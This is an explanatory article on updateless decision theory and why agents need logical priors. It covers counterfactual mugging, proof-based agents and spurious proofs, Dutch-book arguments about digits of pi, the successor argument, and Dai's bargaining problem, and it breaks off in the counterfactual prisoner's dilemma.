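# Logical priors in updateless decision theory: why an agent needs probabilities over mathematical facts

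## How updateless decision theory chooses

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) works out which complete plan looked best before it had learned anything, then does whatever that plan prescribes for its current situation. In most theories of rational choice, by contrast, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it has learned and then picks the action that looks best. Wei Dai published UDT in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong. Researchers who study idealised agents, mostly with future AI systems in mind, have worked on it since.

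To compare plans, an agent needs probabilities, and some of its uncertainty is about mathematical facts, such as the result of a long calculation or what a program, including the agent's own, will output. A *logical prior* is a probability distribution over statements about such facts. The agent fixes it before computing whether the statements are true, then uses it to judge its plans. People who work on UDT still disagree about whether an agent should keep this prior once it starts computing, and about what a good one would look like.

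### Beliefs, plans and observations

Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and an agent must state its probability for red before each draw. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, here 1/2 for red on the first draw. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent lowers its probability for the next draw to 4/9. Revising probabilities in light of evidence is called *updating*. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *policy* specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, including those it never makes.

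UDT is the rule that an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. Despite the name, the agent still uses evidence, because its observations determine which part of the policy applies. Dai (2009) illustrated this with the urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If the agent is scored on the accuracy of each prediction, the policy with the best average score across all possible orders of drawing the balls is to announce the fraction of red balls among those left. After one red ball is drawn, that fraction is 4/9, the same number an updating agent would give.

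Soares and Fallenstein make the general version of this argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). An agent that chooses among policies can always choose to behave like an updating agent, and updating on its observations is usually the best policy. When another policy is better, the agent can choose that one instead, which an updating agent cannot always do. They also note earlier versions of the idea in philosophy. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing between whole policies, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Christopher Meacham proposed a decision procedure similar to Dai's in 2010, a year after Dai.

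### Counterfactual mugging

The two ways of choosing lead to different actions when something in the agent's surroundings responds to what the agent *would* have done. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

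Take the view from before the toss. A policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing on either side. Now take the view from after it. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, the $10,000 drops out of the sum, and the comparison is between −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. It refuses. An agent that follows UDT still weighs the two sides of the coin equally, as its prior did, and pays.

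Nesov specified that the offer comes only once, so paying earns no reputation, and that the agent did not know about the game, so it had no chance to bind itself by contract. Some of the forum's readers objected that the coin has landed and nothing the agent does now can raise its chance of getting the $10,000. Others replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of agent that pays has to pay when asked. The two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing after the toss. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. Yet the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents using either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked early enough. Such an agent has a motive to rewrite itself before the toss. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*,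 say that a decision procedure *tiles* if it never gives its agent that motive.

Whether paying is the right answer depends on the prior. One of Nesov's readers proposed a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If the agent has probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) dollars and the refusing policy is worth 10,000 × *p* dollars, so paying is better only while *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent still takes No-mega into account after meeting Omega, because its choice depends on how likely each predictor was under the prior.

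### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's first version of the theory, which now goes by the name UDT 1.0, has the agent choose only its response to the observation in front of it. Demski and colleagues write it as follows, where *o* is the observation, *A*ₒ the set of actions available on seeing it, *p* the prior, *u* the utility, and π* the agent's own policy:

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A_o} \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,\right]$$

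"Argmax" means the option that makes the quantity after it largest. That quantity is the agent's expected utility under its prior, given that it is an agent that responds to *o* with *a*. The formula does not condition on *o* having happened. An updating agent would add that condition to the right of the bar, which in counterfactual mugging removes the $10,000 from the calculation.

The following year, Dai found a flaw in UDT 1.0, which a problem with two buttons illustrates. An experimenter has the agent press either a red button or a green one, erases its memory of the choice, then offers the buttons again and tells it that this is the second time. The agent knows the payouts throughout: $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Pressing green twice is best, but an agent that follows UDT 1.0 chooses its second press separately from its first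 and has to guess what the first one was. Let *q* be its prior probability that the first press was red, and suppose it treats its present choice as no evidence about the earlier one. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green 10(1 − *q*), so red is worth more whenever *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. The agent can reason the same way about the second press when it makes the first, so it can end up pressing red both times and getting $5 instead of $10.

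The problem arises only because the agent is told which round it is in. If the two offers looked identical, one choice would cover both, and the agent would pick green.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one go, with Π as the set of all policies:

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[\,u \mid \pi^* = \pi\,\right]$$

The agent has four possible policies for the buttons. Pressing green both times yields $10, pressing red both times yields $5, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so the agent picks green both times without having to guess what its other self will do. *UDT1.01* (2024), a post that opens a series on making UDT computable, describes the difference in terms of game theory. It treats the agent in each situation as a separate player, and all the players have the same utility function. These players can get stuck when none of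 them can improve the outcome by changing only their own move, even though they would all benefit from a joint change, which UDT 1.1 makes.

Comparing whole policies takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, the agent might have to act after any of 1,023 histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* also raises an objection that bears directly on priors. An agent that never updates still needs a vast amount of information about its environment, and the usual statements of UDT 1.1 include that information in the problem description without explaining where it came from.

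### The agent as a program inside the world

Both formulas take the prior as given. Dai's original proposal gives more detail on what the prior has to cover, because it treats the agent as a mathematical object. The agent is a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output *Y*. The world is also a program, and it runs *S* somewhere inside it. Since the agent does not know which world it lives in, it considers a list of candidates *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. Choosing *Y* fixes what happens wherever a world program runs *S* on *X*, or runs different code that always gives the same answer as *S*, such as an accurate predictor's model of the agent.

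Counterfactual mugging can be written as a short program that starts the agent's balance at $100. On the losing side of the coin, the program runs *S* and subtracts $100 if the output is "give $100". On the winning side, it runs the predictor, a program that examines *S*, and adds $10,000 if the predictor outputs that *S* would have paid. If the predictor is right, an *S* that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and an *S* that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before.

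To know how the predictor will answer, the agent must work out what the predictor's code does when it examines *S*. The code fully determines the answer, but the agent may not have time to compute it. Dai therefore gave the agent a "mathematical intuition" module, which takes each possible output *Y* and returns probabilities for how the world programs would run if *S* returned *Y*. Let *a* be the module's probability that the predictor will say "pays" if *S* pays, and *b* its probability that the predictor will say "pays" if *S* refuses. Paying has the higher expected value when 0.5 × 10,000 × (*a* − *b*) is more than 0.5 × 100, which means *a* must exceed *b* by more than one percentage point. Paying can therefore be the better choice even when the predictor is very poor, but the agent needs *a* and *b* to determine whether it is.

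McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, turned the proposal into a short formal definition, with the module as a function *M*. Write *E* for a full record of how every world program runs, and *U*(*E*) for its utility. On input *X*, the agent returns

$$Y^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{Y} \; \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

For each *X* and *Y*, the values of *M* must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all the records. In the version for UDT 1.1, *M* takes a whole policy in place of *X* and *Y*. The definition places no other constraints on *M*, and McAllister remarks that Dai did not go into how the module works. Dai called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and described even averaging utilities over mathematical possibilities as a placeholder until someone solved that problem.

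A logical prior would supply the missing probabilities that *M* needs. These could be probabilities about what a predictor outputs or, when a *logical coin* replaces the tossed one, about whether some distant digit of pi is even.

### Proof, consistency and coherence

The proposals for such a prior come mostly from mathematical logic and use its terms. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms define addition and multiplication, and specify that every number has a next one and that any property that holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next holds for all of them. A *proof* in PA is a finite list of sentences in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a machine can check it. The last sentence is a *theorem*. PA *refutes* a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation.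 A theory is *consistent* if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence.

PA is about numbers, but a program and every step of its run can be coded as numbers, so PA can also express claims about what programs do. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes. But if a program finishes, PA can always prove what it outputs. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that the record of the program's run can serve as the proof. PA can likewise settle any particular digit of pi, though the proof may be long.

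*Coherence* extends the idea of consistency to probabilities. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent with respect to PA if it gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and if, whenever PA proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always sum to 1, and sentences that PA proves equivalent get the same probability. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that such an assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of worlds, each of which makes every sentence true or false without contradicting PA.

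Coherence is far too strict a requirement for an agent that is unsure about computations. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) gives the example of the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody can compute this digit, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. A coherent assignment gives the correct value probability 1 and the other nine 0, because Peano arithmetic proves which value is correct and the digit has that value in every world in the mixture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has thought forever.

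No program could produce such an assignment, because it would have to give 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, and no program can separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones. Abram Demski relies on this fact in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* and uses something weaker instead.

The weaker requirement is *propositional coherence*. It keeps only the logical relations that hold because of the words "and", "or" and "not", and treats everything else in a sentence as units with no internal structure. A machine can check these relations by listing every way of making the units true or false. If "the digit is even" is one unit, a propositionally coherent assignment must give probability 1 to "the digit is even or the digit is not even", but it can give 1/2 to "the digit is even", whatever PA proves. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a prior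 that starts from this requirement alone, and a program can compute its probabilities to any accuracy. The agent loses every connection that takes some arithmetic to see, so it may put "the digit is even" at 0.5 and "the digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" at 0.9 without violating propositional coherence.

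## Why an agent needs probabilities for mathematical facts

Dai filled the gap in UDT with a module that returns probabilities. Researchers have also worked out, in some detail, a version without probabilities, in which the agent tries to prove what each of its options leads to. The failures of that version show where probabilities are needed.

### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure they call proof-based UDT. The agent has the text of the world program and of its own program, a finite list of policies, and a list of possible outcomes ordered from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each policy in turn whether Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "if my program outputs this policy, the world program outputs this outcome". It adopts the first policy that has such a proof. If no policy has one, it moves to the next-best outcome, and if it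 runs out of outcomes, it adopts the policy that comes first alphabetically.

In one example, a researcher with a copy of the agent's original code threatens it with a computer virus. The virus would cost each of them $150 million, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. The cautious researcher releases the virus only after working out from the code that the agent will pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent refuses to pay because PA can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, since the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too. PA cannot prove that paying leads to it, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because finding them is part of the proof.

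Now suppose the agent can either take a sure $4 or make a bet that pays $10 if the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰ is even and nothing if it is odd. PA can prove which it is, but the agent doesn't have time to find the proof. It finds a proof that declining the bet leads to $4, but no proof that betting leads to $10 or to nothing, so it declines. It would decline even if the sure sum were one cent. An agent that assigns a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even values the bet at $5 and takes it.

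Soares and Fallenstein avoid the time limit by giving their agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. The procedure still fails in a world with real chance, where no policy provably leads to a given outcome. PA may also be too weak to prove what the agent needs if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

Probabilities do not obviously help with another of their examples. A human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets less than the human despite being the better predictor. The agent based its choice on a logical fact, the human's move, and people who work on UDT disagree about whether an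 agent should do that.

### Actions the agent does not take

The agent's own output is also a logical fact. Its program determines the output just as the definition of pi determines its digits, so "my program outputs *a*" is true for only one action *a*. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent does not take action *a*, every statement of the form "if my program outputs *a*, then Q" is true, whatever Q is.

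Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with a program that always outputs Low. The outcome is worth 1 for Low, and would be worth 2 for Med and 3 for High. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. Proof-based UDT can therefore pick Med as the program's best option. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the procedure does not make this mistake about itself. If PA proved that the procedure would not choose some policy, PA would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then choose that policy despite the proof, which cannot happen if PA is consistent.

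The protection depends on how the agent searches. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and the world program returns the amount it takes. The agent spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x* dollars, and if I take the $10 I get *y* dollars", where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

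The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well.
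5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 by examining the two programs, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
6. By Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The logic is valid and P is true. But the agent treats "if I take the $10 I get $0" as information about what the $10 bill is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the bill.

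They admit that their agent's rule is lopsided, since it acts on a proof only when the proof favours the $5. An agent that searches for any proof of both bills' values, starting with the shortest, takes the $10, because the direct proof is very short. That safeguard is fragile, as the LessWrong post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows. The post, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that acts on proofs from a separate module. The module searches only for a proof that the $5 action is best. Every proof it supplies is valid, but the agent still takes the $5.

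A module can also go wrong without being rigged. cousin_it points out that a long calculation on the $10 branch of the world program lengthens the genuine proof but not the spurious one, which doesn't depend on that branch. Suppose the program pays the $10 only if the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is even, and it is. The genuine proof then has to show that the digit is even, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

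Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty does not solve this, because an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. And if the agent thinks only a hardware fault could make it take the $10, it will judge taking the $10 by what tends to happen when its hardware is faulty. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, works better, because over many similar problems it learns what each action actually yields. But it learns only what the actions yield when nobody expects them. In their example, a candidate for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, but would not hire a candidate whose normal policy was to steal.

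An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs needs the probability of an outcome given an action, which is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and action})}{P(\text{action})}.$$

If the agent is certain it will not take the action, this is 0/0. A logical prior therefore has to give nonzero probability to every action the agent is considering, which means giving some to logically impossible worlds. Fallenstein's rule that an agent should take any action it has given probability zero is one way to guarantee this.

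The guarantee makes the fraction defined, but its value may still be a bad guide. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail in a world where a program outputs something it does not output, and they have no answer. Garrabrant conjectured informally that proof length could help identify the genuine consequences of a false assumption. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where the agent gets 5 if it outputs 2. If it outputs 1, it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is not. The agent outputs 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10.

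A short proof that an action has some consequence does not guarantee that the consequence is genuine. Since PA is consistent, outputting 1 ought to pay 10, yet PA can prove in a few steps that it pays 0. If the agent outputs 1, then PA proves that outputting 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the agent outputs 1, because it can check the agent's run. PA therefore proves that the payment is 10, and so that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, and in that case the payment is 0.

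### The price of a bet on a digit

The usual argument that uncertain beliefs should be probabilities is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose the agent sets prices for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the digit is even and one that pays $1 if it is odd, and has to buy or sell at those prices. If it prices both at 60 cents, a bookmaker sells it one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. If it prices both at 40 cents, the bookmaker buys both and gains 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when a single probability distribution yields all its prices.

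*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) uses the example of the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. Someone who has not computed the digit and thinks all ten values equally likely would price a ticket that pays the digit in dollars at $4.50. A bookmaker who sells the ticket at that price pays out $2 and gains $2.50 in every possible world, because the digit is the same in all of them. Under de Finetti's theorem, a loss that occurs in every possible world is guaranteed, so $4.50 is incoherent and the only coherent price is $2.

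A bookmaker who has already seen the result of a coin toss can also take money from an agent that prices heads at 50 cents. Under the theorem, this loss is not a fault in the agent, because the coin could have landed the other way. That defense fails for a digit of pi, which is the same in every possible world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point, made in 1990, that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not in order to take money from the agent. The statistician Leonard Savage had complained in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to obey the theory in full, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

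The argument still has some force, because the agent can avoid the 20-cent loss without knowing anything about pi. It only has to notice that the digit is either even or odd. To avoid every loss, it would have to settle every mathematical question it might bet on. One response is to limit the bookmaker's computing resources too. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and covers traders with limited computing resources. Logical induction rests on a similar restriction.

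A bet on the agent's own output raises a further difficulty, because the agent can make the statement true or false by choosing. In the discussion of *Approaching logical probability*, a LessWrong commenter took this as a reason to doubt that probabilities are the right tool. The commenter thought any correct definition would have to depend on what the agent was going to do with the probabilities. The five-and-ten agent supports this worry, since its belief that the $10 bill is worthless leads it to make that belief true. The objection is weaker for the digit of pi, which the agent's choices don't affect.

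### Relying on a later self

An agent with more time ahead of it can also leave the bet to its later self, which will have computed the digit. The agent does not know what that self will find, or there would be no point in waiting. If it gives "even" a probability of 1/2 and trusts the later computation, waiting is worth

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $4 = $7,

because the later self will bet if the digit is even and take the sure $4 if it is odd. Deciding now is worth $5, so the agent should pay up to $2 for the computation. If it thinks the later self will get the parity wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth $6.50.

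An agent that accepts only proofs cannot make this calculation, and has trouble trusting its later self. It would want a proof that whatever its later self proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S is true" only when PA already proves S. So PA cannot prove in advance that a PA proof that the digit is even would be correct, unless PA also proves that the digit is even. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle, and it gets worse when the later self reasons in a stronger system. Garrabrant and colleagues note that human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time, and they want a reasoner that uses probabilities to do the same.

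### Logical omniscience and attempts to relax it

Standard probability theory rules out this calculation as well, because a coherent agent is certain of every digit of pi from the start. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it must be at least as sure of the 87,653rd digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. This problem is called *logical omniscience*, because the theory treats the agent as if it already knew everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent has no reason to compute the digit. Yuan explains that it can still learn some mathematics, but only what its axioms leave open. For example, an agent that starts from PA can come to believe that PA is consistent.

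The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Later proposals differ in which logical relations the agent must respect:

- Ian Hacking, in 1967, applied the law about implication only once the agent has proved the implication, and left it to the agent to decide which possibilities to count.
- Daniel Garber, in 1983, required only something close to propositional coherence.
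- Gaifman, in 2004, restricted the rules of inference so that logically equivalent sentences no longer automatically get the same probability.

All three allow a probability of 1/2 on "the digit is even". But Seidenfeld and colleagues object that Garber's and Gaifman's rules are still too strict, because the logical relations a real reasoner misses need not form any neat class. Garber's agent, for instance, would have to get every truth table right, and the table for a sentence with 300 separate parts has about 10⁹⁰ rows. Hacking's proposal is too loose, since it is unclear what would still count as incoherent. UDT also needs a decision theory for acting on the loosened probabilities, and none of the three provides one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent waiting for a proof of an implication still has no guidance on what probabilities to use in the meantime.

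Good also described a device that Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt to pi. A helper, whom Good called the Statistician's Stooge, picks random points in a circle and tells a statistician only how many fall in a certain region. The region is a square inscribed in the circle, so the true fraction is 2/π, but the helper doesn't tell her this. She can therefore coherently be unsure of the fraction, as she could of any other unknown fraction. In their example, after 10¹⁶ points she is more than 99.9% sure that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The helper, who knows how the fraction relates to pi, can then report that she is at least that sure the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2.

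This works only if someone else knows which fact to hide and what to replace it with. It is also infeasible for the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of points, so each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to let the agent be incoherent and measure how incoherent it is, by dividing the bookmaker's guaranteed gain by a measure of the size of the bets. In the version they use for mathematical facts, a price of *p* for a quantity whose true value is *c* is incoherent to degree |*c* − *p*|, so $4.50 for the sixth digit scores 2.5 and $2.10 scores 0.1. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that starts with incoherent beliefs about a quantity such as 2/π and updates them by the usual rule on random samples almost surely becomes less and less incoherent and converges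 on the truth. This gives a limited reasoner grounds for using the ordinary rules of probability even though it does not fully satisfy them. But the result requires a stream of samples that bear on the unknown quantity, and an agent cannot work out how incoherent its price for a digit is until it has computed that digit.

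## The case for keeping one logical prior for good

Before computing a digit of pi, an agent might assign a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even. Some people who work on UDT think the agent should keep using that 1/2 to judge its policies even after it computes the digit, just as UDT does with a tossed coin.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, raised the question in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). In his version, Omega looks at the millionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the $100, and if it is odd, Omega pays the $10,000 on the same condition as before. The agent can't compute the digit when it chooses its decision procedure, but it can by the time Omega asks.

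Before the agent knows whether the digit is even, the calculation is the same as for the coin, and agreeing to pay has an expected value of $4,950. Once the agent has a proof that the digit is even, Slepnev writes, the request looks like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

The agent's prior does not have to be 50:50. If the prior gives "even" a probability of *p*, the policy of paying is worth 10,000 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* dollars, which is positive as long as *p* is below about 0.99. An agent whose prior gave "even" a probability of 1 would refuse.

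Demski points out in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) that using UDT does not by itself determine whether an agent pays. A UDT agent that considers only worlds consistent with what it has proved will pay if it cannot compute the digit and refuse if it can. An agent that proves more theorems as it runs will therefore switch from paying to refusing once it can compute the digit, although its earlier self would prefer that it still pay.

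A reply to Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) tries to do without a prior by writing the problem as two short programs. The agent searches only short proofs, Omega searches proofs long enough to simulate the agent, and proving the digit's value takes a still longer proof. The agent adds up what each action provably yields in the even case and the odd case. It finds a short proof that paying yields −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900, so it pays. But it pays only because it finds no proof of what refusing leads to. To work that out, it would have to know that Omega can't determine the digit, and no short proof establishes this. Demski replied that an agent with probabilities could guess from experience that the digit is hard to compute.

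### The successor argument

Slepnev's main argument treats a commitment as a piece of programming.

1. An AI has to write a successor, a program P that will face the mugging. The AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
2. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will have all the computing power it needs.
3. Omega asks P for money only if the digit is even, so the AI has just one thing to specify: whether P pays when Omega asks. That is a single bit.
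4. If P pays, the AI wins $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses $100 when it is even. If P refuses, the AI gets nothing either way. Choosing the bit is the same as accepting or declining a bet at those stakes.
5. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 values the bet at $4,950, so it writes a P that pays.
6. P computes the digit, finds that it is even, and pays anyway. A successor that refused at this point would be one its author would not have built.

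Slepnev had posted an earlier version of this argument in the replies to Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), where Nesov objected to step 3. Nesov argued that a program can act on facts its author had no access to, so the AI should let P compute the digit and act on the result. That is right in general, but it makes no difference here. Omega asks for payment only when the digit is even, so "pay if asked" and "pay if asked and the digit is even" are the same instruction.

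Slepnev concludes that UDT needs a logical prior written in from the start, which the AI then follows for good. Once P has computed the digit, the 1/2 describes how much P cares about what happens if the digit is odd, and no longer what P believes. Slepnev calls such numbers "logical degrees of caring" and regards them as the creator's arbitrary choice, like the weights that UDT's ordinary prior gives to different physical worlds.

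The argument assumes, first, that the AI bets on digits of pi as it would on coins and, second, that it should not end up with a successor its earlier self would have rejected. Slepnev was unsure of the first assumption, and conceded that he might only have shown that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty. But an agent without probabilities over digits would again turn down a good bet on a digit for a sure cent. A reply to *Two Types of Updatelessness* defends the second assumption by arguing that an AI that refuses because of its theory would not keep that theory for long, since it would see the value of rewriting itself beforehand, just as with a coin. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant similarly calls updatelessness basically the only known way to make an agent that stays stable when it reflects on itself.

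The argument establishes which program to write. A commenter under Slepnev's post replied that Dai was asking the harder question of which theory an agent should follow when it already knows the digit and nobody built it to pay. To such an agent, the successor argument only describes what an author would have wanted. Slepnev answers that theories of this family are supposed to make commitments unnecessary by having the agent do whatever it would have committed to. That answer relies on accepting this aim, and someone who rejects it for coins has no reason to accept it for digits.

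Someone who accepts updatelessness for coins will find it hard to make an exception for digits. Another reader imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination the agent can find by solving a mathematical problem. The agent learns the solution and the contents at the same moment, and until then its ignorance of one feels the same as its ignorance of the other. If Omega bases its offer on what is in the safe, an agent that is updateless about coins but not about mathematics has to decide whether it was ignorant of the contents or of the solution.

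### Dai's bargaining problem

The post by Dai that prompted all this has two agents in it. One cares only about the number of paperclips and the other only about the number of staples. Omega computes the millionth digit of pi and arranges the universe accordingly:

| | Digit odd | Digit even |
|---|---|---|
| Omega gives control to | the paperclip agent | the staple agent |
| The universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

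The digit is odd, and the paperclip agent has checked the calculation. The staple agent now asks it to hand over control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit.

They would have. If each keeps what Omega gives it, the paperclip agent expects

0.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips,

and if they swap it expects

0.5 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹,

which is ten billion times as many. The staple agent's figures are the same. Now that the digit is known to be odd, though, handing over control costs the paperclip agent 10¹⁰ paperclips and gains it none.

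Nesov at first thought the paperclip agent should keep everything, since both sides know the digit and the staple agent has nothing left to offer. Dai asked him to suppose that Omega had explained the arrangement before revealing the digit, and had given the agent a chance to rewrite itself. An agent that would otherwise keep control should then rewrite itself to hand control over. Nesov had no theory under which the agent would refuse, and said he no longer knew the right answer. It bothered him that learning the digit makes the agent worse off whatever the digit turns out to be. An agent that learns it has won expects 10¹⁰ paperclips and one that learns it has lost expects none, and both are far below the 5 × 10¹⁹ it expected beforehand.

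The swap makes sense only if the staple agent would also have handed over control had the digit been even. Most of Dai's readers assumed it would have, but one would hand over control only if sure of this.

Dai also considered a more practical case, in which two people build an AI together and must decide how much weight to give each person's goals. They can fix the weights now, before they know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it can serve each of them, or have the AI set them later, when it knows more. An agent that keeps its logical prior would have the AI honour the deal they would have made without that knowledge, even if one of them turns out to lose heavily by it. Dai left open which approach was right.

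### The agent as Omega's simulation

Both arguments so far appeal to what the agent would have wanted earlier. Garrabrant's argument, which Demski reports from memory, is addressed to the agent as it is now, when it already has the proof.

Omega simulates the agent to find out whether it would pay. The simulated agent faces the request only if it finds that the digit is even, so when the digit is odd, Omega has to fake the simulated agent's calculation. An agent that has worked out that the digit is even therefore can't tell whether it is the real one, which has calculated correctly, or the simulated one, which Omega has fooled. Agreeing to pay costs the agent $100 if it is real, but if it is simulated, agreeing costs nothing and earns the real agent $10,000.

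Garrabrant thinks it is a mistake to finish the argument by giving each possibility a probability. Suppose Omega asks for $15,000 instead of $100 and runs two simulations instead of one. An agent that counts its copies gives itself a 2/3 chance of being simulated, so it values paying at 2/3 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $15,000, or about $1,667, and pays. Yet the policy of paying loses $2,500 on average, and the second simulation doesn't change that. Garrabrant's agent chooses the policy it would have endorsed in advance, so it pays $100 but refuses to pay $15,000.

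The argument gives even an agent that cares only about the real world a reason to doubt its proof. It depends on how Omega makes its prediction, though Demski wondered how much. If Omega proves a theorem about the agent's code instead of running it, there may be no simulated agent that the real one could mistake itself for. Critics go further and deny that "what the agent would do if the digit were even" has any definite meaning when the digit is odd.

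### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing back. Chris Leong and Slepnev independently found a variant in which it does get something back, and Leong restates it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100, whichever way the coin landed. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on the other result.

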